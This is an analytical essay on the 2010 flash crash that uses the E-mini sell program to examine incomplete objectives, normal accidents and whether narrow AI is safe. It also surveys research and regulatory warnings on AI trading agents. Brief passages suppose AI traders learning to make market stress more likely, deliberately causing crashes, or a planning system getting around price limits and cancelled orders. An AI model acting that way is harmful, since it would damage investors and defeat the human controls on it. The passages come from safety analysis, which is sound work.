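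Traders often limit large orders to 5% or 10% of average daily volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva think this is reasonable for individual stocks but can be much more costly in index futures. In their theory, the effect of selling a given percentage of daily volume, measured against the price's usual swings, grows with the cube root of the market's dollar volume. If one market trades 1,000 times as much as another, selling the same percentage has ten times the effect. So the E-mini's enormous volume was a poor reason to think a percentage rule would be safe there.

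Unlike the fund, Navinder Sarao aimed to manipulate the market, but Aldrich and colleagues found that orders like his had almost no effect on the price. This supports the view that a bad goal does little harm without orders that move the market. However, comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because Sarao placed his orders where they were unlikely to trade, while the fund wanted its orders to trade.

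If a fraudster had sent the program's exact orders at the same times, hoping to cause a panic, the exchange would have matched them in the same way. Other traders couldn't have seen the difference in purpose, so they would have reacted in the same way too. The goal affects the market only through the orders it leads someone to send. It still has plenty of influence, because someone who wants a crash will look for a thin market, while a hedger has good reason to avoid one.

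Other traders' beliefs about the goal may matter even when the goal itself doesn't. If they had known that a mutual fund was hedging and would stop after 75,000 contracts, more of them might have bought. Secrecy protects an execution algorithm's client, but it also makes it easier for other traders to mistake an ordinary hedge for a sign of bad news.

Even with perfect comparisons, we might not be able to divide the blame between the orders and the market. When harm depends on two conditions together, removing either one can prevent most of it. Suppose that either a slower sale or a deeper market would have reduced the fall from 5.12% to 0.61%. Each change alone would then remove 88% of the fall, and the two percentages would add up to 176%.

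### The objection that the goal was incomplete

Someone can accept all these comparisons and still argue that the program was given the wrong goal. No sensible fund wants to sell 75,000 contracts no matter how low the price falls. It wants a hedge at a reasonable cost, and it presumably doesn't want to disrupt the market it is selling in. The program followed its instruction on 6 May exactly, but that instruction specified only a quantity and a share of volume, leaving out price and time, so it covered only part of what the fund wanted.

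On this view, the earlier sale is evidence for the objection. Its algorithms took account of price and time, so the two sales differed in objective rather than method, and the one with the better objective did no comparable damage. A goal without bad aims still satisfies premise 1 as worded, but the objector will say that premise 1's standard is too low. The unsurprising lesson would then be that people should specify their goals properly.

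This framing comes from AI safety research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem of negative side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. An objective that covers one part of a large environment may give no weight to the rest. They argue that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

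The sale fits this pattern fairly well, with the market in place of the vase. One important difference is that the robot breaks the vase because that makes its task easier, whereas the damage to the market made the hedge worse and, as Menkveld and Yueshen point out, cost the seller a lot of money.

Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs imposed on people who had no part in a decision. Investors whose shares sold at absurdly low prices suffered an externality, but the fund group's own losses were not one, so even an objective that counted only the client's money would have given the program a reason to slow down. This strengthens the objection, because the instruction was incomplete even by the client's own standards.

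Amodei and colleagues also describe objectives that reinforce themselves. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, they become more popular still, and a brief burst of interest can make an advertisement permanently dominant. The feedback loop in the volume rule is similar, but Amodei and colleagues were discussing systems that try to maximise a score, and the 2010 program wasn't maximising anything.

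### Could anyone have written a complete objective?

To write a complete instruction beforehand, the designer would have had to list every market condition that could make the sale dangerous, which is harder than seeing afterwards what was missing. The danger depended on how other people would react, so the designer would have needed to know how many more contracts intermediaries were willing to hold, how much collateral arbitrageurs had left, and what price move would make other firms' systems pause. Most of this information was private, and some of it didn't exist yet because other traders' decisions would depend partly on what the program did.

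The problem also arises outside markets. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that any model of a complex real-world setting will be incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that to avoid side effects, a system has to understand the value of everything in its environment, including things its objective doesn't mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares the problem to incomplete contracts in economics, since no contract can specify what should happen in every situation.

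But people still write useful price limits into incomplete contracts. The reply defeats the demand for a perfect objective, but the objector only needs a safer instruction than the one the program had. For example, a strict cap on sales relative to the depth of the order book could have sharply reduced the program's selling without anyone having to predict how other traders would behave.

Amodei and colleagues suggest a general version of such a limit, in which the designer gives a system a restricted budget of impact on its environment. Impact is hard to measure, though. If it meant any change from the starting price, a fall caused by news from Greece would count against the program. A better measure would compare what happens with what would have happened without the program. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that does roughly this, by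 penalising actions that make the world very different from how it would be if the system had never existed. Researchers still can't settle what would have happened in the flash crash without the program, and the program would have had to work this out within minutes.

Inaction isn't always a safe baseline either. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. A fund that stops halfway through a hedge remains exposed to the risk it was trying to avoid.

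Suppose the designer had tried to protect the market by telling the program not to lower the price by more than 1%. The program would still have needed to estimate its own effect on the price. The conventional view, the square-root rule and Kyle and Obizhaeva's later formula all predict a fall of less than 1%, so a program using any of them would have gone ahead. It would have had a reasonable objective but the wrong model of the market. Amodei and colleagues treat a bad objective and a bad model as different kinds of fault, so improving the objective alone would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

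The program could instead have tracked the actual price and stopped after a 1% fall. On 6 May it would have stopped by 2:40 p.m., before the plunge. But the E-mini's typical daily move in the previous month was also about 1%, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva, so under this rule ordinary price changes would often have stopped a harmless sale.

The dispute about the goal is partly a dispute about words. If "objective" includes every constraint that would have prevented the harm, then any correctly working program that does harm has an incomplete objective by definition, and no evidence could count against the objection. The two sides could also agree on a milder claim, that a goal can be free of bad aims and still leave out something important.

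People disagree, though, about whether anyone could have found the danger by reading the instruction. A careful reader in 2010 could have noticed that it had no price limit, but could not have worked out from the instruction alone whether the omission would cost the fund a little money or help set off a crash, because that depended on the order book and on other firms' programs. The view that reading the instruction would be enough is even harder to defend in Bayraktar and Munk's model, where two programs with perfect estimates of their own impact can still cause a crash together, so a reviewer could approve each program separately and miss the danger.

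### Were the people who chose the settings at fault?

The failure may simply have been human, since people chose the 9% rule and left out the price limit. Daly took roughly this view in the trade press, in *The Telltale Trade*. He denied that the cause was systemic and blamed a badly timed trade by someone who didn't know the market's full depth. He also questioned using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" to sell so much so quickly. Yet he thought it could have happened to anyone, which makes the trader sound more unlucky than careless.

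How much blame the trader deserves depends on what a competent person could have expected. The participation rate was lower than usual for such programs, and the standard formulas predicted a small effect. But the firm had used a gentler method for a sale of at least the same size, trading was far heavier than normal, and the public could see much of the order book. A competent trader should probably have expected a bad price, but it would have been much harder to foresee that shares in Accenture would trade at one cent.

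People had much clearer warnings before the crash of October 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva recount that SEC staff had published a study months earlier describing how portfolio insurance could cause a market meltdown, though it dismissed the possibility as remote. In July 1987 Hayne Leland, an academic closely associated with portfolio insurance, told a congressional committee that a fall of about 4% could require portfolio insurers to sell $4 billion. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, those sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4%, so the selling was already close to sustaining itself.

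Nobody had that formula in 1987, but people knew roughly how much the insurers might sell. In 2010, other traders didn't know the size of the fund's order, and the fund didn't know how close its trading partners were to their limits, so no one had all the information needed to predict the crash. This makes the purely human explanation less convincing.

That explanation also doesn't refute the original argument. People choose the settings of every execution algorithm, including the ones that do no harm. Those choices matter when we decide who should pay for the damage or change their practices. But the same careless choice might have cost the fund very little if the market had been calmer.

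### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought investigators were too ready to blame people. His normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory through two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly because there is little slack or time to respond. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled,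 and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents normal because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

At Three Mile Island, four failures combined. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

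In *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (Nautilus, 2015), Chris Clearfield and James Weatherall applied the theory to 6 May. In their account, the layers of technology that connect exchanges, data providers and traders' secret strategies make the market complex. It is also tightly coupled, because trading is fast and firms rely on similar data, assumptions and safety checks. The comparison with Three Mile Island fits the 9% rule particularly well, because trading volume was also a correct but misleading reading, and the program responded to it as designed.

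Clearfield and Weatherall argued that it is a mistake to ask whether the fund or Sarao caused the crash. Like Aldrich and colleagues, they compared the market to a sandpile, whose state matters more than the grain that starts a slide. They reasoned that such crashes would be much more common if a single large order could move the market by 5%. That is a good argument that the sale alone wasn't enough to cause the crash, but it doesn't show that the size of the trigger is irrelevant.

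Perrow's theory covers accidents that start with two or more failures, though these may be very small, and he added that in the purest cases nobody did anything seriously wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, extended the idea to parts that haven't failed but interact in unsafe ways. Perrow's original version fits the flash crash if the missing price limit, the stub quotes and the late reports of SPY trades count as small failures.

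Perrow used the label "normal accident" sparingly. He called the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters avoidable because people had made large mistakes. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he argued that the 2008 financial crisis wasn't a normal accident either. The financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed key people who knew how much risk they were imposing on others. The flash crash is a better candidate by this standard, since there is no good evidence that the fund's managers knew they were risking a crash.

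The theory does not easily explain why the crash happened when it did. US markets were complex and tightly coupled throughout 2010 but crashed like this on only one afternoon. Perrow complained that investigators blame conditions they find after an accident without checking places that had the same conditions and no accident. His complaint also applies to explanations that rely on complexity and coupling alone. The market's structure helps explain how the disruption reached hundreds of shares, but the large sale and the thin order book do more to explain why it began that afternoon.

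Dulac and colleagues also thought Perrow was too pessimistic about prevention. He was right that extra safety devices can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. On 6 May, firms' automatic pauses similarly protected each firm while removing buyers from the market. But engineers can also make systems simpler or loosen the links between their parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats whatever might sink them. The five-second pause in the E-mini was this kind of safeguard, because it could trigger without anybody knowing who was selling or why.

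Loosening the links between markets might make them more stable, but it would take more capital in total to keep trading orderly. That extra capital helps to absorb a shock. In a hypothetical example from Kyle and Obizhaeva, dividing the 1929 stock market into 125 separate markets of equal size would have reduced the price impact of the forced selling to a fifth. But separation can make things worse for one large seller in one market, and Menkveld and Yueshen think this happened to the fund when arbitrage broke down.

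## What does the case say about the safety of narrow AI systems?

The program that sold E-minis on 6 May 2010 probably helped set off a crash that reached hundreds of shares and funds, even though it had three limits that people sometimes cite as reasons to call an AI system safe. It was narrow, meaning that it did only one kind of task, it couldn't plan, and it had few available actions. It had no model of the market and learned nothing from its own sales. It could only sell one type of contract, up to a total of 75,000.

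The crash is a counterexample to the claim that narrow AI systems are safe if "safe" means that a system can't contribute to serious harm. But it is no evidence against the claim if "safe" means that people can stop the system and it doesn't work against them, because nobody lost control of the program. The fund group or its broker could presumably have cancelled the order at any time before 2:51 p.m.

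The program was hardly an AI agent either. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) loosely describes agentic systems as ones that can reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human involvement, and act as if pursuing an objective. Of these properties, the 2010 program clearly had only the ability to affect the world with little human involvement. Its user had specified the method almost completely, and it would have sold 9% of volume whether or not that still served the hedge.

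### How writers on AI risk use the crash

Bostrom (2014) retold the crash in a short box in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He called this a digression because the programs involved weren't particularly intelligent and the threat they created was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligent machines.

Bostrom drew some specific lessons from the flash crash. Simple programs can have complicated effects when they interact, and risk can build up unnoticed as people add new parts to a system. A sensible instruction can also go badly wrong when the assumption behind it fails. Professionals assumed that trading volume was a good measure of liquidity, and the program kept acting on that assumption after it had stopped being true. The exchange's automatic pause worked because its designers had expected events too fast for people to handle. Bostrom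 thought superintelligence would also require automatic safeguards.

The lesson about volume holds up well, but Bostrom's account of the crash is more dramatic than the evidence supports. He described a spiral in which hot-potato trading raised volume and the program responded by selling faster and faster. The loop appears much weaker in the regulators' figures, and CME Group put the program's share of trading below 5% during the steepest part of the fall. Even without a spiral, though, a program that ties its selling to volume will sell too fast in any busy market that is short of buyers. His point about automatic safeguards needs a qualification, because many trading firms' systems also paused automatically that afternoon, which removed buyers when they were most needed.

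In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues used the crash as a leading example of a feedback loop between automated traders. They argued that competition forces firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so we should expect more such instability as fast AI agents spread. They also worried that if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, those agents may all try to sell at once.

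Their case study never mentions the sell program. It attributes the surge in trading volume to high-frequency traders, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' share of trading fell that day, from 34% to 29%. Since total volume roughly doubled, high-frequency traders can account for only about a quarter of the increase. The argument about speed doesn't fit the fund group either, because it was competing with nobody and had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a similar sale.

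Other writers on AI agents also leave the seller out. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions only feedback loops between trading algorithms. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts Hammond and colleagues' case study and adds that autonomous agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation, or even to cause one deliberately. That is plausible, but the crash is poor evidence for it, because the sell program had no strategy for doing either. The sell program is the most useful part of the story for judging whether narrow systems are safe, because it was simpler than the high-frequency traders' programs and wasn't designed to profit from anyone.

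OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence isn't a threat yet* (2015) quotes a warning that a machine "doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage" if people give it enough power. The quoted passage attributes flash crashes to minor software bugs, but nobody has found a bug in the 2010 program. This makes the warning about power more serious, because fixing bugs would not have removed the danger.

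### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could build advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. It would be like Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that people might be unable to check the plans a very powerful tool recommended. Gwern Branwen later argued that competition would push people to let their tools act without waiting for approval.

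The 2010 program placed orders without human approval, even though it didn't search for plans the way the agents in this debate do. Taking away a system's ability to plan is therefore not enough to make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

If the program had been only a tool that recommended a sale each minute, a trader would have had to approve about 19 sales and would have seen the price falling, which the program's volume rule didn't take into account. That might well have helped, but approval protects the market only if the trader pays attention and knows something that isn't built into the program. Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings in 2022, and in 2010 a trader who trusted the standard price-impact formulas would have seen little reason to refuse.

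Branwen's argument describes arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders well, since a firm that waited for human approval would lose its trades to faster competitors. It explains the fund's choice less well, because the fund seems to have handed the sale to a program for convenience. People may give up control for convenience even without competitive pressure.

### Limiting what a system can do

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that people might safely operate a narrow agent if its limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. Designers can restrict it further by limiting its actions to its own field, such as driving a car. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that this removes every risk, and they warn that narrow systems might collude. The flash crash doesn't contradict them, because their argument is mainly about loss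 of control.

They also propose using a separate AI system, one that makes predictions but doesn't act, to check whether an agent's next action could plausibly cause harm. On 6 May, such a checker would have evaluated a series of small, ordinary-looking sell orders. To detect the danger, it would have needed data on the size of the whole order and how few buyers remained.

Limits on actions can restrict different things:

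| What the limit restricts | Example for the 2010 program | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of action | It may only sell E-minis | It can sell at any speed and at any price |
| The size of the action | It may sell at most 75,000 contracts, or at most 250 a minute | A size that is harmless in a deep market may be harmful in a thin one |
| The effect of the action | It must stop once the price has fallen by 2% | The limit may stop a harmless sale because of unrelated news, or act too late |

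The 2010 program could take only a very narrow range of actions and sell only a set total, but nothing limited its effects. The first limit ruled out many kinds of harm, and the second guaranteed that the selling would end, unlike the runaway orders from Knight Capital's router in 2012.

But these limits did not keep the harm in proportion to the order. Bostrom and Hammond et al. both put the temporary loss in market value at about $1 trillion, more than 500 times the $1.9 billion of futures that the program sold during the fall. The comparison exaggerates the program's role, because many others were also selling and most of the loss soon disappeared, but it still shows that a list of permitted actions is a poor guide to possible damage when other traders can react to those actions.

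*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can use, lists features that make a tool riskier: acting instead of only gathering information, working in unconstrained settings, involving high stakes, serving many fields or places, and being built by an AI. The 2010 program acted and involved high stakes, though it worked in one market and was written by people. A reviewer using this list would have noticed some danger, but would still have needed to look at the order book to see that the same permission to sell was much more dangerous at 2:30 p.m. than it had been that morning.

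Defenders of narrow systems can fairly point out that on 6 May the program did not resist being stopped or deceive the people running it. It concealed the size of the order from other traders, but the fund wanted this. It did not seek more money or influence, and it stopped once it had sold 75,000 contracts. Index prices recovered within about half an hour, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. A system that could plan and had a reason to keep selling might have tried to get around a price limit or a cancelled order.

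Execution algorithms also complete an enormous number of orders without incident, so narrowness counts in a system's favour. But narrowness gave only partial protection in the flash crash, and other safeguards also contributed to the recovery. The program did nothing to help investors whose shares sold at half price, and many of those trades were never cancelled.

### When programs learn how to sell

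The 2010 program followed a rule written by people. Researchers now train execution algorithms with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions over many practice runs and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward.

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For example, it might have 10,000 shares left, 20 minutes to sell them, and buy orders for 3,000 shares at the best price. It then chooses an action, such as selling 500 shares. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), the agent earns its reward by keeping implementation shortfall low, and a run ends when the agent has sold all its shares or the time is up. If the price was $10.00 at the start and the agent sells 500 shares at $9.98, the shortfall is $10 and the reward is minus 10. Over many runs, the agent should learn to sell more when there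 are many buyers.

An agent like this could avoid the 2010 program's main mistake if its state includes market depth. Its objective is just as benign, and it also doesn't account for losses to other investors. But a reviewer would find the agent harder to check. Anyone could read the 9% rule and notice that it lacked a price limit, whereas a neural network stores its policy in many numbers that people can't easily interpret.

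An execution agent's safety also depends on the simulated market it trains in. According to *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), most researchers train these agents in simulations where price impact follows a fixed formula or where the other traders follow fixed rules. Real market makers change their prices when they notice heavy selling. An agent trained only with traders who never change their behaviour has had no chance to learn what happens when they do.

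Other sellers create a further problem, even if every seller wants only a good price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) uses a game in which two agents sell the same asset. If S is the price at the start of a period and V is the total that both agents sell in it, then with periods of length 1:

price both agents receive = S − aV

next period's starting price = S − κV + a random change

Here a measures temporary impact and κ measures permanent impact. Suppose each agent has 100 shares to sell over two periods, the price starts at $100, a is $0.002 and κ is $0.0018. If both sell 50 shares in each period, each can expect a shortfall of $29. But one agent can reduce its shortfall to about $28.08 by selling 70 shares in the first period, before the other's sales have lowered the price. The other agent's shortfall then rises to $30.80.

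If both agents reason this way, each sells about 64 shares in the first period and has a shortfall of $29.82. Neither agent's objective is to harm the other or disrupt the market, but each has a reason to sell faster because the other is also selling.

Agents that learn may avoid this race. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) found that two basic agents stayed close to the competitive result, but agents with memory could do better. Cooperation in this game means spreading sales out more evenly, which would probably disrupt the market less, although regulators would normally worry about competitors that learn to cooperate without any agreement.

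Learning can also help an execution algorithm's opponents, with mixed results. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, researchers trained a market maker and tested it against a program that bought or sold in equal time slices. The market maker's Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they vary, rose from about 40 to 150 when the program was buying but fell from about 38 to −5, meaning it lost money, when the program was selling. The program's trading costs were lower than in an earlier experiment, and the researchers suggested that the market maker might have learned to steady prices. A real market maker that lost money whenever somebody sold heavily might leave the market, as some firms did in 2010.

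### Many similar agents in one market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests whether an ordinary sale can cause a flash crash in a simulated market with many AI traders. Without those traders, a simple sell program lowered the share price by 2.6%, and the market absorbed the sale. The researchers then added trading agents that run on large language models and counted how often the same sale turned into a flash crash.

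| Model behind the agents | Number of agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 200 | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 94% |
| Gemini | 600 | 58% |
| Gemini | 800 | 92% |

The DeepSeek agents sold when the falling price left them with losses. The Gemini agents bought part of the dip, which probably explains why it took more of them to cause a crash. False news also caused crashes. After a fake press release about the company Emulex, 200 agents running on any one of the models crashed the market in 92% of runs.

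Selling into a crash also hurt the agents' own investors. In a crash that the agents did not start, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their investors' shares for at least 5% less than the shares were worth. Those investors finished 6.9% behind someone who had kept the shares.

These percentages depend heavily on how the agents trade. Across the middle 90% of the trading policies that the researchers considered, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the sale into a crash in anywhere from 40% of runs to all of them. For 800 Gemini agents, the figure ranged from no runs at all to every run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that similar agents can turn a harmless sale into a crash than that they usually will. The crashes stopped when the researchers gave the agents a faster way to respond and put hard limits on their trading.

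An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), described in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. They gave language models a test of herding that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Each participant received private information and could see what others had chosen. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants follow the crowd against their own information, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

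The two results are compatible, because agents can act alike without copying each other. If 300 agents run on the same model and see the same falling price, they may all independently decide to sell. We also can't infer from Hansen and Lee's experiment how the models behave in a crisis, when they may be more likely to follow the crowd.

Markets in which every trader learns are even harder to predict. In *Agentic Limit Order Books*, Rosenzweig (2026) studies simulations of such markets and considers it unclear whether the usual assumptions about liquidity and price impact hold in them. He argues that testing a strategy against learning agents, rather than replaying old market data, is like playing a chess engine instead of studying past games.

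### What officials warn about, and what they have seen

Financial authorities have similar worries, but most of what they describe is a forecast. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that firms using the same few models or data sources might take similar positions and then sell together under stress. Each firm could manage its own risks well and still contribute to the sell-off, because firms often lack the information or the incentive to consider the whole market. The Bank also said that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, even if nobody gave them that goal.

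In April 2025, the Bank of England said that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Trading firms mostly ran their more complex models within fixed rules and with people involved. In the Bank's 2024 survey of financial firms, 55% of AI uses included some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading, and they have probably risen since.

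The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has become more specific about how AI affects markets. In October 2024 it described most uses of AI in markets as an extension of existing trends, and expected larger changes to come in the medium or long term. By July 2026, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) reported that some AI-based funds already adjusted their holdings much faster than traditional funds, which amplified price swings when many models responded to similar signals. Adrian still described AI's overall effect so far as "evolutionary rather than disruptive", and thought AI-driven trading improved liquidity and lowered costs in normal conditions.

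Adrian predicted that future flash crashes might come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting at once to the same information. But the 2010 crash already involved many programs reacting together, and it involved no known coding error. Neither Adrian nor the Bank of England attributed an actual crash to AI systems that had learned to trade.

People can also crowd into the same trades without AI. The newsletter Future Nexus described a sell-off in mid-2026 among investors who had read the same essay, bought the same shares and borrowed against them. It also reported that the Bank of England was running simulations of AI herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. These simulations may eventually replace some of the guesswork with evidence.

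In a June 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian warned that AI may bring fast automated trading to markets where buyers are scarcer, trading is less centralised, and circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. The 2010 case makes this problem easy to overlook because all E-mini trades went through one exchange, so its five-second pause could stop every trade in the contract. When the same company paused trading in sterling futures in 2016, it could not stop trading in the currency itself.
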